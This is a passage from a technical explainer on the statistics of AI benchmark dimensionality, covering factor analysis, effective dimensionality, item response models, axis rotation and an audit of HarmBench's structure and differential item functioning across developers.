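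Tests of model fit did far worse, indicating two factors rather than one in at least 97% of the surveys under every condition. The exact percentages do not apply to pass/fail benchmarks, but parallel analysis became more likely to find too many factors as the number of questions rose, and benchmarks have hundreds. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reviews an older simulation by Green that used pass/fail answers, in which the usual methods also generally found too many factors.

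The standard correction is the tetrachoric correlation. It estimates the correlation between the aptitudes underlying a pair of items from four counts (how many models passed both, neither, only the first, and only the second). With enough models, it would be close to 0.5 for every pair in the 20-item example, and the spurious axis would disappear. In van der Eijk and Rose's simulations, the polychoric correlation, the equivalent for more than two categories, cut the 36% to 5% and the 43% to 16%.

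The correction assumes that the aptitudes follow a bell curve, and it needs a lot of models. If no model passes the harder item of a pair and fails the easier one, the estimate goes to 1, whatever the true correlation. The random data used in parallel analysis also have to match the real data, because tetrachoric correlations are noisier than ordinary ones. *Searching for G* reanalysed a short reasoning test for people. Parallel analysis on tetrachoric correlations kept five factors when the random data were drawn from a bell curve, and two or three when they were resampled from the actual answers.

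### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality (ED) needs no random data. It summarises the eigenvalues, λ, in one number:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If K axes share the variation equally, ED is K. Real items also have variation of their own, and this raises the figure. Consider two sets of six items:

| | Eigenvalues | (Σλ)² | Σλ² | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups of three, correlated 0.5 within a group | 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
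| One group of six, correlated 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 36 | 13.5 | 2.7 |

The true counts are two and one, so both figures are too high.

It helps to rewrite the formula. Σλ² equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the correlation table, so for n items

ED = n / (1 + (n − 1)m)

where m is the average squared correlation between different items. ED therefore depends on how strongly the items correlate on average, and the pattern of the correlations makes no difference. In the two-group example, m is 0.1. Six items in a single group that all correlate at 0.32 have the same m and the same ED of 4. So a high ED may come from several distinct abilities or from a single one that the items measure poorly.

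The rewritten formula also shows that pass/fail scoring raises ED. For 100 items that measure one ability, with an underlying correlation of 0.5 and pass rates of 50%, ED is 3.9 when calculated from the underlying correlations and 8.3 when calculated from the observed pass/fail correlations.

Sha and Zhao introduced ED to AI evaluation in *BenchScope* and calculated it for 22 benchmarks in eight areas, using results from more than 8,400 models. They subtract each item's pass rate but do not rescale the items to equal variance, so the rewritten formula is only approximate for their figures. The lowest values, down to 1.2, come from benchmarks for which they had only three or four columns, and ED cannot exceed the number of columns. Among the benchmarks with question-level data, ED ranges from 1.5 for BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard, to 33 for one version of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140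 practical programming tasks.

As a baseline, Sha and Zhao calculate the ED of a matrix with no structure. With N models, unrelated items have an average squared correlation of about 1/N, so the ED of T such items is roughly TN/(T + N). For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items and 134 models, the baseline is 106 and the observed ED is 7.9. All 22 benchmarks fall below their baselines, but this is a weak test because it shows only that the answers have some structure.

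On four benchmarks, Sha and Zhao also ran parallel analysis:

| | Items × models | ED | ED with tetrachoric correction | Dimensions kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | about 1 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 × 52 | 6.2 | about 3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | about 4 | 4 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | about 16 | 9 |

In tests on simulated data with between one and 20 abilities, ED ranked the datasets almost perfectly but overestimated the number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The error was larger when there were few abilities, so a benchmark that measures a single ability might have an ED close to SWE-bench Verified's 7.9. Parallel analysis came closer to the true numbers but took longer to run.

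Sha and Zhao describe ED as an upper bound on the number of dimensions. This is usually right for pass/fail data, because noise inflates ED so much, but it isn't guaranteed. ED squares the eigenvalues, so a large first dimension can hide a small second one. For example, if the only eigenvalues are 9 and 1, there are two dimensions but ED is 100/82 = 1.2. This may have happened with BFCL, where ED is 1.5 but parallel analysis kept three dimensions (though Sha and Zhao's separate permutation test found only one). A low ED is therefore weak evidence that one dimension is enough.

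ED also rises with the number of models. BigCodeBench's ED drops from 29 to 7 when the matrix includes only ten models. To compare six benchmarks fairly, Sha and Zhao cut each to 300 items and 50 models. BigCodeBench then had an ED of 19.7, SWE-bench 7.5 and BFCL 1.5, and the ranking of all six by ED did not change. ED is therefore not the number of abilities a benchmark tests, but it is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by variety or to spot redundancy among the scores of a suite such as the Open LLM Leaderboard.

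### Correlations that one ability leaves unexplained

A more demanding test is to fit the one-ability model and examine what it fails to explain. The analyst subtracts the predicted chance of passing from each tested model's result on each item (1 or 0), then correlates these residuals between items. In the invented benchmark, the Rasch model gives A and B the same ability estimate, but B passes more medical questions than predicted and A passes fewer, so the residuals of the medical questions are positively correlated.

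Unequal difficulty distorts the results much less here than with raw correlations, but some of the distortion can return if the fitted curve has the wrong shape. On hard multiple-choice questions, weak models guess right more often than the two-parameter curve predicts. Their residuals are then too high on all the hard questions, and this alone makes the residuals for those questions correlate.

Small model pools cause a different problem because unrelated items can have strongly correlated residuals by chance. With 29 models, the correlation between the residuals of two unrelated items varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19. A benchmark of 428 items has 91,378 pairs, and around 3,000 of them would have a correlation beyond ±0.4 by chance, so an analyst who searches for striking pairs will always find some. It is safer to choose groups of items in advance and compare the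 average residual correlation within groups to the average between them.

### Whether a dimension returns with other models

A dimension that exceeds chance in one pool of models may be absent from another. To test this, an analyst can split the models randomly into two halves, extract the components from each, and check whether each item's loadings are similar in both.

Sha and Zhao conclude that BigCodeBench has eight or nine statistically significant dimensions and two or three reproducible ones, far fewer than its ED of 29 suggests. They compared its components with those of 100 matrices with shuffled columns, and only eight exceeded chance. The first was 12 times as large as its random counterpart, and the eighth was only 3% larger. They then split the 153 models in half 50 times. The loadings on the first component had an average correlation of 0.86 between halves, and those on the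 second 0.69. From the third component on, the average was below 0.5.

The first component explains 16.5% of the variance and is general programming ability. The second explains 3.8% and separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. Sha and Zhao confirmed this by using the second component to predict whether developers describe their models as code-specialised or general-purpose. Given a random pair with one model of each type, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time. A contrast between easy and hard tasks would be unlikely to predict this so well. A split-half test may not rule out such a contrast, because the easy tasks are easy in both halves.

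The estimate of two or three could be somewhat low, partly because each half has only about 76 models. When several components explain similar shares of the variance, their order and direction are also close to arbitrary, so the third component in one half may be a mixture of the third, fourth and fifth in the other. BigCodeBench's fourth, sixth and ninth components, for example, explain 1.5%, 1.4% and 1.2% of the variance. Comparing whole sets of components would avoid this problem. On the other hand, two random halves usually contain closely related models, which makes components look more stable than they would be with new model families, so splitting the models by developer is a harder test.

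The ED is high because most tasks correlate only weakly with each other. In BigCodeBench, 93% of task pairs correlate at less than 0.3. Sha and Zhao think this is because the tasks call for different kinds of reasoning. They rule out variety of subject matter as the cause, because 100 tasks that all use the pandas software library have an ED of about 18, and 100 tasks from seven libraries have an ED of about 19. But noise also weakens correlations, and a model that makes one attempt at a programming task may pass or fail partly by luck. Since most of the components don't replicate, noise probably explains much of the high ED.

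### Predicting hidden answers

A model with two abilities always fits the data at least as well as a model with one, because it has more parameters to adjust. The analyst wants to know whether the two-ability model also predicts new answers better.

Two formulas, AIC and BIC, approximate this without any new answers. Both use the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed data. Under AIC, an extra parameter is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under BIC, the increase must exceed half the natural logarithm of the number of answers, which is 5.4 for 91 models and 565 items. Katupputhur Ramprasath, in *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, compared three statistical models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and BBQ. On all six, a model with two abilities had the best AIC, and the Rasch model, the simplest of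 the three, had the best BIC. Neither result is strong evidence, because the theory behind both formulas assumes a fixed number of parameters, and here every new item or test-taker adds more.

A more reliable method is to hide some of the answers, fit models with one, two and three abilities to the rest, and compare how well they predict the hidden answers. Stewart and colleagues did this for HarmBench, as the next section describes. Near-copies in the pool can still mislead the analyst, because an extra dimension may improve the predictions only by capturing how similar the copies are.

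Predicting whole tasks is harder than filling in scattered gaps. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* introduces a dataset for this purpose, WILD. It covers 65 models from 26 organisations and 109,564 items from 163 tasks, and every model answered every item. Most of the paper's analysis excludes models that reason at length before answering. Parallel analysis kept up to three components, and the first explained almost 70% of the variance.

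The study fitted its item parameters on 55 models and tested them on the other ten, repeating this with 20 different splits of the models. The prediction method used a test model's answers to a few items from 16 tasks to estimate that model's abilities and predict its score on 112 other tasks. The multidimensional statistical model included a general ability that affected performance on every item, plus further abilities with their own loadings. With this model, the method chose each new item based on the answers so far. Its predictions were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 after 128.

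A one-dimensional model did worse across tasks, and the gap grew with the number of tasks and items. But when both models had to predict the rest of the same task, there was almost nothing between them:

| Average error within one task (percentage points) | 2 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 8.93 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Several abilities | 8.53 | 5.46 | 3.38 |

One would expect this if most single tasks are nearly one-dimensional and the differences lie between tasks. The comparison is a fairly easy test for both models, because the 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, so a held-out task may closely resemble one the method has seen.

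The best number of dimensions also changed with the amount of data. Two worked well with few tasks and items, and more than three could do better with many. So the test shows how many dimensions are worth estimating from the available answers, which may be fewer than the abilities the tasks draw on.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a negative result with known power

All of these tests can miss a real second dimension. A negative result is informative only if the analyst knows the test's power, which is how often it would detect a second dimension if there were one. Sharma and colleagues calculated this power for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions fall into eight subject domains such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Developers and the people who run leaderboards often read each domain's score as a measure of a separate capability.

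Their matrix had 29 models and 428 multiple-choice items without images, after they removed 85 items that every model failed. The tetrachoric correlations for so few models were mutually inconsistent, which ruled out the usual factor analysis. They chose four simpler statistics instead:

- Treat each item as a point whose coordinates are the 29 models' results, extract the first three principal components, and calculate the share of variance that the domain labels explain (domain R²).
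- Remove the general ability and check whether the remaining correlations are higher within domains than between them.
- Estimate each model's ability separately in the four domains with at least 50 items, and correlate these estimates with overall ability.
- Compare how the models rank in each pair of domains.

None of these has an obvious cutoff. With 29 models, domain labels explain some variance by chance even if there is only one ability. So Sharma and colleagues simulated hundreds of datasets with 29 models, 428 items and a single ability, using the difficulties and discriminations they had estimated from the real answers. They counted a result as evidence for separate domains only if fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets gave one as extreme. The real domain R² was 0.035, which was below the cutoff of 0.042. The simulated average was 0.031.

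Then they simulated datasets that did contain separate abilities. In some, mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering and chemistry drew on one ability and the remaining domains on another. In others there were three abilities. They varied the correlation between the abilities and recorded how often each statistic passed its cutoff. The ranges below cover the versions with two and three abilities:

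| | Real value | Average with one ability | Detection rate if abilities correlate at 0.8 | Detection rate if they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain R² | 0.035 | 0.031 | 79% | 100% |
| Extra correlation within domains, in standard deviations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% | 84–97% |
| Lowest correlation between domain ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% | 74–85% |
| Median correlation between rankings in two domains | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% | 80–97% |

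In the third row, the ability estimates in all four domains correlated with overall ability at 0.81 or more. These correlations are weak evidence for a single ability because the test has little power. A single ability would give a lowest correlation of about 0.82 on average, but the test would miss two or three abilities correlated at 0.8 about four times out of five. The domain R² is better evidence because it would probably have detected abilities correlated at 0.8 or less. It detects abilities correlated at 0.9 only about a third of the time, so the study can't exclude domains that differ slightly.

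The comparison of rankings did reject a single ability. Its value was 0.43, and only 0.6% of the one-ability datasets had a value that low. Running four tests makes a false alarm more likely, but the result would still be significant after a strict correction, which multiplies 0.6% by four to give 2.4%. However, this result is hard to reconcile with those of the other tests. A value of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, and at that level domain R² would almost certainly have passed its cutoff.

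One explanation is that the simulated one-ability data were too tidy because their item parameters came from only 29 models. Sharma and colleagues checked this and found that the simulations closely matched the real data in how well items correlated with the total (0.29 against 0.30) and in reliability (0.95 against 0.96). Another explanation is that models have strengths in particular domains that do not follow the two or three blocks in the simulations. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domains do not behave as separate abilities, although models' rankings shift somewhat from one domain to another.

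When they repeated the analysis with all 36 models, domain R² rose to 0.043, just above the old cutoff. However, that cutoff applies to 29 models, and they did not simulate a new one for 36, so the result is largely inconclusive.

The abstract describes the benchmark as dominated by a single general reasoning factor. The four statistics support a narrower claim, because they all depend on the domain labels. They can show that chemistry and the humanities are not clearly separate abilities for these models, but they would not detect a dimension that runs across the domains, such as the split between multi-step calculation and specialist recall that Jiang and colleagues found in MMLU-Pro.

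## Finding the groups of questions that behave differently

If one dimension is not enough, the analyst has to work out which questions belong together. In an exploratory analysis, the analyst derives the groups from the response matrix and looks at the content of the questions only afterwards. This can find groups that nobody would have proposed, such as the BabiQA clusters that share a correct answer, but some of the groups may be noise. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst fixes the groups in advance, for example by question type, and checks whether a statistical model with those groups predicts answers better than one without them. This needs far fewer parameters and the groups already have names, but it can only test groupings that somebody has thought of.

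### Clustering by correlation

The simplest exploratory method is hierarchical clustering. It starts with every item (or category, or benchmark) on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. A common measure of distance is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two columns of results, so the distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for none. Under average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between all pairs with one member in each group.

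For example, among three of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench merge first because models' abilities on them correlate at 0.89, a distance of 0.11. OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests, correlates with them at −0.77 and −0.67. These correlations give distances of 0.23 and 0.33, so it joins the pair at the average, 0.28.

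Without the absolute value, the distance would be 1 − r, which would put OR-Bench-Hard 1.77 and 1.67 away from the other two. It would seem to have nothing in common with them, although it measures much the same trait in the opposite direction. But the absolute value also hides this reversal, so analysts should check the signs of the correlations within a group before averaging its members.

Clustering produces a tree, and the number of groups depends on where the analyst cuts it. For these three benchmarks, a cut at 0.2 gives two groups and a cut at 0.3 gives one. The method returns groups even when the data are pure noise. It also puts each item in exactly one group, which is wrong for an item that draws on two abilities.

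### Exploratory MIRT

Exploratory MIRT can represent such items. It fits the MIRT formula from the first section without fixing any loadings in advance, and the analyst chooses only the number of dimensions. Items with similar loadings across the dimensions form a group. Because the formula has a separate term for difficulty, an easy item and a hard one that measure the same ability can have similar loadings even if their raw correlation is low.

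The drawback of fitting several dimensions is that the many parameters make overfitting more likely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one to four dimensions to the answers of 134 models on 5,055 safety items, which meant estimating up to about 25,000 parameters. To guard against overfitting, they estimated the item parameters on four fifths of the models and calculated how probable those parameters made the remaining models' answers. The log-likelihood of those answers rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, by 6,794 with a third and by 2,286 with a fourth. One dimension is clearly too few, but the gains shrink too gradually to show how many dimensions are best.

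This fit was a check on the main analysis, which estimated one ability per benchmark and then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities. That method can give wrong results if some items depend on two abilities at once, such as refusing harmful requests and telling the truth. The item-level fit did not assume that each item measures only one ability, and its results were much the same.

### Why the axes and signs are not fixed

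The answers determine how well a set of dimensions predicts, but they do not determine the direction of the axes. Take the model with abilities (1, −1) from the first section, with one item that draws only on arithmetic and one that draws only on medicine. The table shows what happens if the analyst turns both axes by 45 degrees:

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's abilities | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
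| Loadings of the arithmetic item | (1.5, 0) | (1.06, 1.06) |
| Loadings of the medical item | (0, 1.5) | (1.06, −1.06) |
| Σ a_k θ_k for the arithmetic item | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Σ a_k θ_k for the medical item | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both versions give the same predictions, and would for any other model or item, so we cannot use the answers to choose between them. The original axes represent two separate abilities, while the turned axes represent a general ability, on which both items load equally, and a contrast between arithmetic and medicine. Two papers could therefore present the same result as conflicting findings.

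The sign of a dimension is arbitrary too. Multiplying both its loadings and the models' abilities on it by −1 leaves every product unchanged, so a program may return a tendency to refuse in one run and a tendency to comply in the next. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which ran factor analyses on language models' questionnaire answers, warns about this. The relative signs of the loadings are still informative. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' one-dimensional fit, HarmBench loaded at +0.92, SORRY-Bench at +0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. A program could reverse all three signs, but OR-Bench-Hard would still have the opposite sign from the other two.

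Software needs some rule to settle the axes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' item-level fit used echelon constraints, which set some loadings to zero so that the first item can load only on the first dimension, the second item only on the first two, and so on. This makes the solution unique but not necessarily meaningful, since the axes depend on which items come first. Analysts therefore usually rotate the axes afterwards to look for a position where each item has a large loading on one dimension and near-zero loadings on the rest.

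Orthogonal rotations, such as varimax, keep the axes at right angles, which assumes that the abilities are uncorrelated across models. Oblique rotations, such as oblimin and promax, allow other angles and estimate the correlations between abilities. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) compares ten rotation methods of both kinds on the same datasets.

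Suppose a benchmark contains arithmetic items and medical items, each group loads at 0.8 on its own ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. An oblique rotation can recover this structure exactly. An orthogonal rotation cannot run an axis through each group, because its axes must be 90 degrees apart and the groups are only 60 degrees apart. Its most symmetric solution gives every item a loading of 0.77 on one axis and 0.21 on the other. Both solutions imply the same correlations between items, but a reader of the orthogonal one may wrongly conclude that every arithmetic item also requires some medical knowledge.

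Oblique rotation is the safer default for AI models, because larger and newer models tend to be better at most things. It still allows two abilities to be unrelated. Using oblimin, an oblique method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm, and 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness. An orthogonal rotation would have set both correlations to zero.

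Two oblique rotations can also lead to different interpretations of the dimensions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used rotation to look for anchor benchmarks, which load mainly on one dimension and so help interpret it. The paper's four anchors held up under both methods it tried, but each method also pointed to an alternative set, and the two alternatives shared only MATH. Promax pointed to MATH, IFEval, ARC and GPQA, while ℓ1 rotation pointed to MATH, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MuSR.

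Rotation also affects the order of the factors, so the first rotated factor may not be the direction along which models differ most. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes this caution about its own results. Rotation does not change the solution's predictions or the correlations it implies between items, so a finding that certain items belong together is more reliable than the name given to a factor.

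### What the text of the questions adds

Methods that use only the response matrix cannot place a new question until several models have answered it. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, get round this by using the text. A language encoder turns each question into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a small trained network converts this into a vector. Each AI model also gets a vector, learned from its passes and fails. The chance of a pass is

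P(pass) = σ(projection of the model's vector on the question's direction − length of the question's vector)

The direction of a question's vector represents the kind of ability the question needs, and the length represents its difficulty. For example, if a model's vector has length 2 and a question's vector has length 1 and points the same way, the model's chance of answering correctly is σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. If the two vectors are at right angles, the chance is σ(0 − 1) = 0.27.

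Yao and colleagues trained the system on 112 models and ten benchmarks, then sorted the MMLU questions into 57 clusters by direction. The clusters' agreement with MMLU's 57 subjects was about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They also computed an arithmetic direction from three mathematics subjects and searched for other questions with similar directions. One was a virology question that gives a city's population and death counts and asks for the prevalence of a disease, which is essentially a ratio problem. Searching with the encoder's raw embeddings, which were not trained on passes and fails, tended to return questions that merely contained numbers.

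So the text of the questions helps mostly when combined with the answers. Research on questionnaires for people suggests the same. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing the wording of such questionnaires, describes a study by Feraco and Toffalini in which similarity of wording correlated at 0.67 with the correlations between people's responses. About half of the factor structures that did not fit the wording still fitted the responses.

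Prediction accuracy also varies across unfamiliar benchmarks. When Yao and colleagues left one benchmark at a time out of the training, accuracy fell only slightly on MathQA and LogiQA but much more on MMLU and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. An analyst can use a new question's text to guess which group it belongs to, but should check the guess against real answers if the question is unlike those in the training set.

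### Fixing the groups in advance

In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst lists which abilities each item draws on in a table called a Q-matrix, and sets all other loadings to zero. If each item loads on only one ability, this also fixes the axes except for their signs, because rotating them would give items nonzero loadings where the table requires zeros.

The table can be very detailed. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated all of them for 41 models. A language model assigned the questions to abilities, and experts reviewed the list of abilities and spot-checked 10% of the assignments. For each ability, they correlated the models' estimated ability with their accuracy on the questions linked to it. The abilities with weak correlations consistently had fewer than ten questions. Even a strong correlation is limited evidence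 that an ability is distinct, because the estimate and the accuracy come from the same answers, and a single overall ability would also correlate with accuracy on most groups of questions. To show that a grouping is needed, the analyst has to compare it with a simpler one.

### The HarmBench audit

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues asked whether HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, measures a single attribute they call harmful refusal, which is a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of its datasets might measure this attribute, but on three, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

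The matrix covered 81 models and the 398 items described earlier (199 direct requests, 99 contextual ones and 100 for copyrighted text). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had each scored every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the best mark.

They hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. Because the fitting procedure can stop at a fit that isn't the best one, they ran it from 20 random starting points each time and kept the run that best fit the visible answers. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would give about 0.63.

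| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden answers | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter (2PL) | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| 2PL with three request types | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| 2PL with seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model gives each item a floor, which is the minimum chance of passing that even the weakest model has. It was the best one-dimensional model, but the model with three request types beat it by 0.060 to 0.067 on all five splits. The worst of the 20 runs with three types beat the best one-dimensional run on every split.

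The larger gap, between 0.470 and 0.258, should not be taken as the effect of adding dimensions, because the fitting procedure seems to have failed for the two-parameter model. That model contains the Rasch model as a special case, so a good fit to the visible answers should be at least as close as the Rasch fit. The published AIC values imply that it was much worse, with −2 times the log-likelihood at about 24,100 for the two-parameter model and 16,200 for Rasch. With three request types, the log-loss of the Rasch model falls from 0.330 to 0.263, which is evidence against a single dimension that does not depend on the 0.470.

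Exploratory models with anywhere from two to ten dimensions predicted about equally well, so there is no clear best number. They predicted less well than the model with three named request types, even though a three-dimensional exploratory model can reproduce any solution that the named types allow. Overfitting is part of the reason, but the exploratory model also fitted the visible answers slightly less well. Its higher log-loss is therefore only weak evidence that the named types are the right ones.

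The seven domains are HarmBench's own content categories, such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Grouping by domain predicts marginally better than grouping by request type but needs 1,363 parameters instead of 1,039, and Stewart and colleagues prefer the simpler version. They conclude that one dimension is too few but don't claim to know the true number. As a further control, fitting random groups of 199, 99 and 100 items would show how much of the improvement depends on the content of the groups.

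#### What the copyright items measure

In the three-type model, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. The ability for copyright requests correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. HarmBench may therefore be a one-dimensional test with 100 unrelated copyright items attached.

Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared two models on the rest. A one-dimensional two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.293, and a model with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests had a log-loss of 0.278. The second model was better on all five splits, so some structure remains, but the difference of 0.015 is small, and they do not regard it as proof of two distinct attributes. For many purposes, combining direct and contextual requests into one score would probably lose little information, whereas adding the copyright items changes what the score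 measures.

The memorisation explanation from the first section is plausible. If the judges treat garbled song lyrics as harmless, a small model that remembers lyrics poorly could pass many copyright items and still write phishing emails on request, while a large model that knows the lyrics would have to decline to pass.

Stewart and colleagues did not measure memorisation, and there are other possible explanations. For example, developers may train models on copyright separately from other harms. One could test the memorisation explanation by asking the same models to recite songs and poems that are out of copyright, which they have no reason to refuse. If it is right, the models that recite these most accurately should fail more of HarmBench's copyright items, at least among models that refuse direct requests equally often. The separation does not seem specific to these models, since Ai2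 also found, with 100 others, that the copyright items align much less with safety than the rest of HarmBench does.

#### Do models from different developers pass different items?

The audit's other test uses information outside the response matrix, namely who built each model. In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups of test-takers with the same ability pass it at different rates, which suggests that the item measures something besides the intended ability. A difference in the groups' average scores is not enough to show DIF, because one group may simply have higher ability.

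Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, the only two developers with at least eight models in the pool. Their main method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, works like this:

1. Estimate each model's ability and sort the models into three bands (low, middle and high).
2. For one item, count the passes and fails of each developer's models within each band.
3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio, which compares the odds of passing for equally able models from the two developers.
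4. Repeat for every item, and flag those whose odds ratio is too far from 1 to be chance.

Here are invented counts for one item, with groups of the same size as in the audit:

| Ability band | Developer X: pass / fail | Developer Y: pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 / 5 | 3 / 1 |
| Middle | 3 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| High | 5 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

The combined odds ratio is

Σ (X passes × Y fails / N) / Σ (X fails × Y passes / N)

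where N is the number of models in the band. This gives (2×1/11 + 3×1/11 + 5×0/10) / (5×3/11 + 4×3/11 + 2×3/10) = 0.45/3.05 ≈ 0.15. The odds of passing for X's models are about a seventh of those for equally able models from Y.

With 398 items, some odds ratios will be extreme by chance. To set a cutoff, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme odds ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its odds ratio was more extreme than 95% of the recorded values, so the chance of any false alarm across the set is about 5%. As a check, they ran a logistic regression for each item to predict a pass from the model's ability and developer, a method that does not need bands.

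| Score used to match the models | Items | Flags, Mantel–Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single HarmBench ability | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Direct requests only | 199 | 0 | 2 |
| Contextual requests only | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Copyright requests only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The main method flagged 13 items when it matched models on a single ability, but only one when it matched them separately for each type of request. When it matched them separately for each of the seven harm domains, it flagged two items, both in cybercrime.

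A mixed score can produce such flags even when no item is faulty. Models A and B both score 60 on the invented benchmark, but A is better at arithmetic and B at medicine. If one developer's models all resembled A and another's all resembled B, matching on total score would pair the first developer's models with the second's, so many arithmetic items would seem to favour the first developer and many medical items the second. Matching models on arithmetic ability for the arithmetic items and on medical ability for the medical items would remove the pattern.

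The audit's results fit this explanation, but Stewart and colleagues give several reasons not to treat them as proof. The separate ability estimates come from the same items that the test examines. If Anthropic's models are more cautious about contextual requests, for instance, their estimated ability on those requests will already include this, so the test will have no difference to flag. The groups are small, and models from one developer aren't independent, which may have inflated the original 13. The judges may also be biased (one of them, GPT-4o, is an OpenAI model).

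The drop from 13 to one also depends on the strict cutoff. With a separate 5% cutoff for each item, about 20 of the 398 items would exceed it by chance, but 94 did under the single ability and 50 did across the three separate scores. The differences between developers therefore shrink considerably but do not disappear.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 78% of items on average and the open ones 51%. After matching the models on overall ability, they flagged no items under the strict cutoff, meaning that no item showed a gap clearly different from what ability predicts.

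DIF can be much more widespread when the items change between groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared benchmark questions in English with versions in other languages. On average, 48% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, behaved significantly differently from English, as did 32% of those in MMLU. These percentages can't be compared directly with HarmBench's 13 out of 398, because the number of flagged items depends heavily on the cutoff. But with this much DIF, it is risky to pool translated items with the originals, because a group found in the pooled data may not correspond to an ability.

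### Twenty categories, seven groups

HarmBench has one score for items that behave differently. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has the opposite problem, with 20 categories that overlap heavily. Sha and Zhao correlated the category scores of 109 models and clustered them with average linkage on 1 − |r|. They report seven groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
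| Dialogue over several turns | 5 |
| Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
| Recognising that no function is relevant | 1 |
| The "live" version of the relevance test | 1 |

(The sizes add up to 19, so the published list leaves out one category.)

Scores on simple calls in the three programming languages correlate at up to 0.84, since a model that can fill in a function's arguments in Python can usually do so in Java. The live relevance test correlates negatively with most other categories, perhaps because a model that readily calls functions does well elsewhere and badly when it should not call one. These negative correlations cannot be very strong, because the distance uses the absolute value of the correlation, and a strong one would have put the category in another group.

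Finding seven groups is consistent with Sha and Zhao's question-level analysis, in which one component accounts for 81% of the variance, because distinct groups can still correlate strongly with each other. If categories correlate at 0.9 within groups and 0.7 between them, clustering will find the groups easily even though one general ability accounts for most of the variance.

Noise may also have raised the number of groups. Random error limits the correlation between two categories to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variance that is not error. If two categories measure exactly the same ability but have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, they will correlate at 0.6, which is a distance of 0.4. A category with few questions can therefore end up in its own group because its score is noisy. Three of the seven groups have a single member,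 so it is worth checking the reliability of those categories before treating each as a separate skill.

Merging categories also has a risk. Sha and Zhao point out that two items with highly correlated results may test different capabilities that current models happen to have together. If a developer trained a model intensively on Python tools and neglected Java, the model's scores on the three simple categories could diverge. An evaluator can safely report one number for them now, but should keep the separate results in case that happens.

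### Groups that do not reflect abilities

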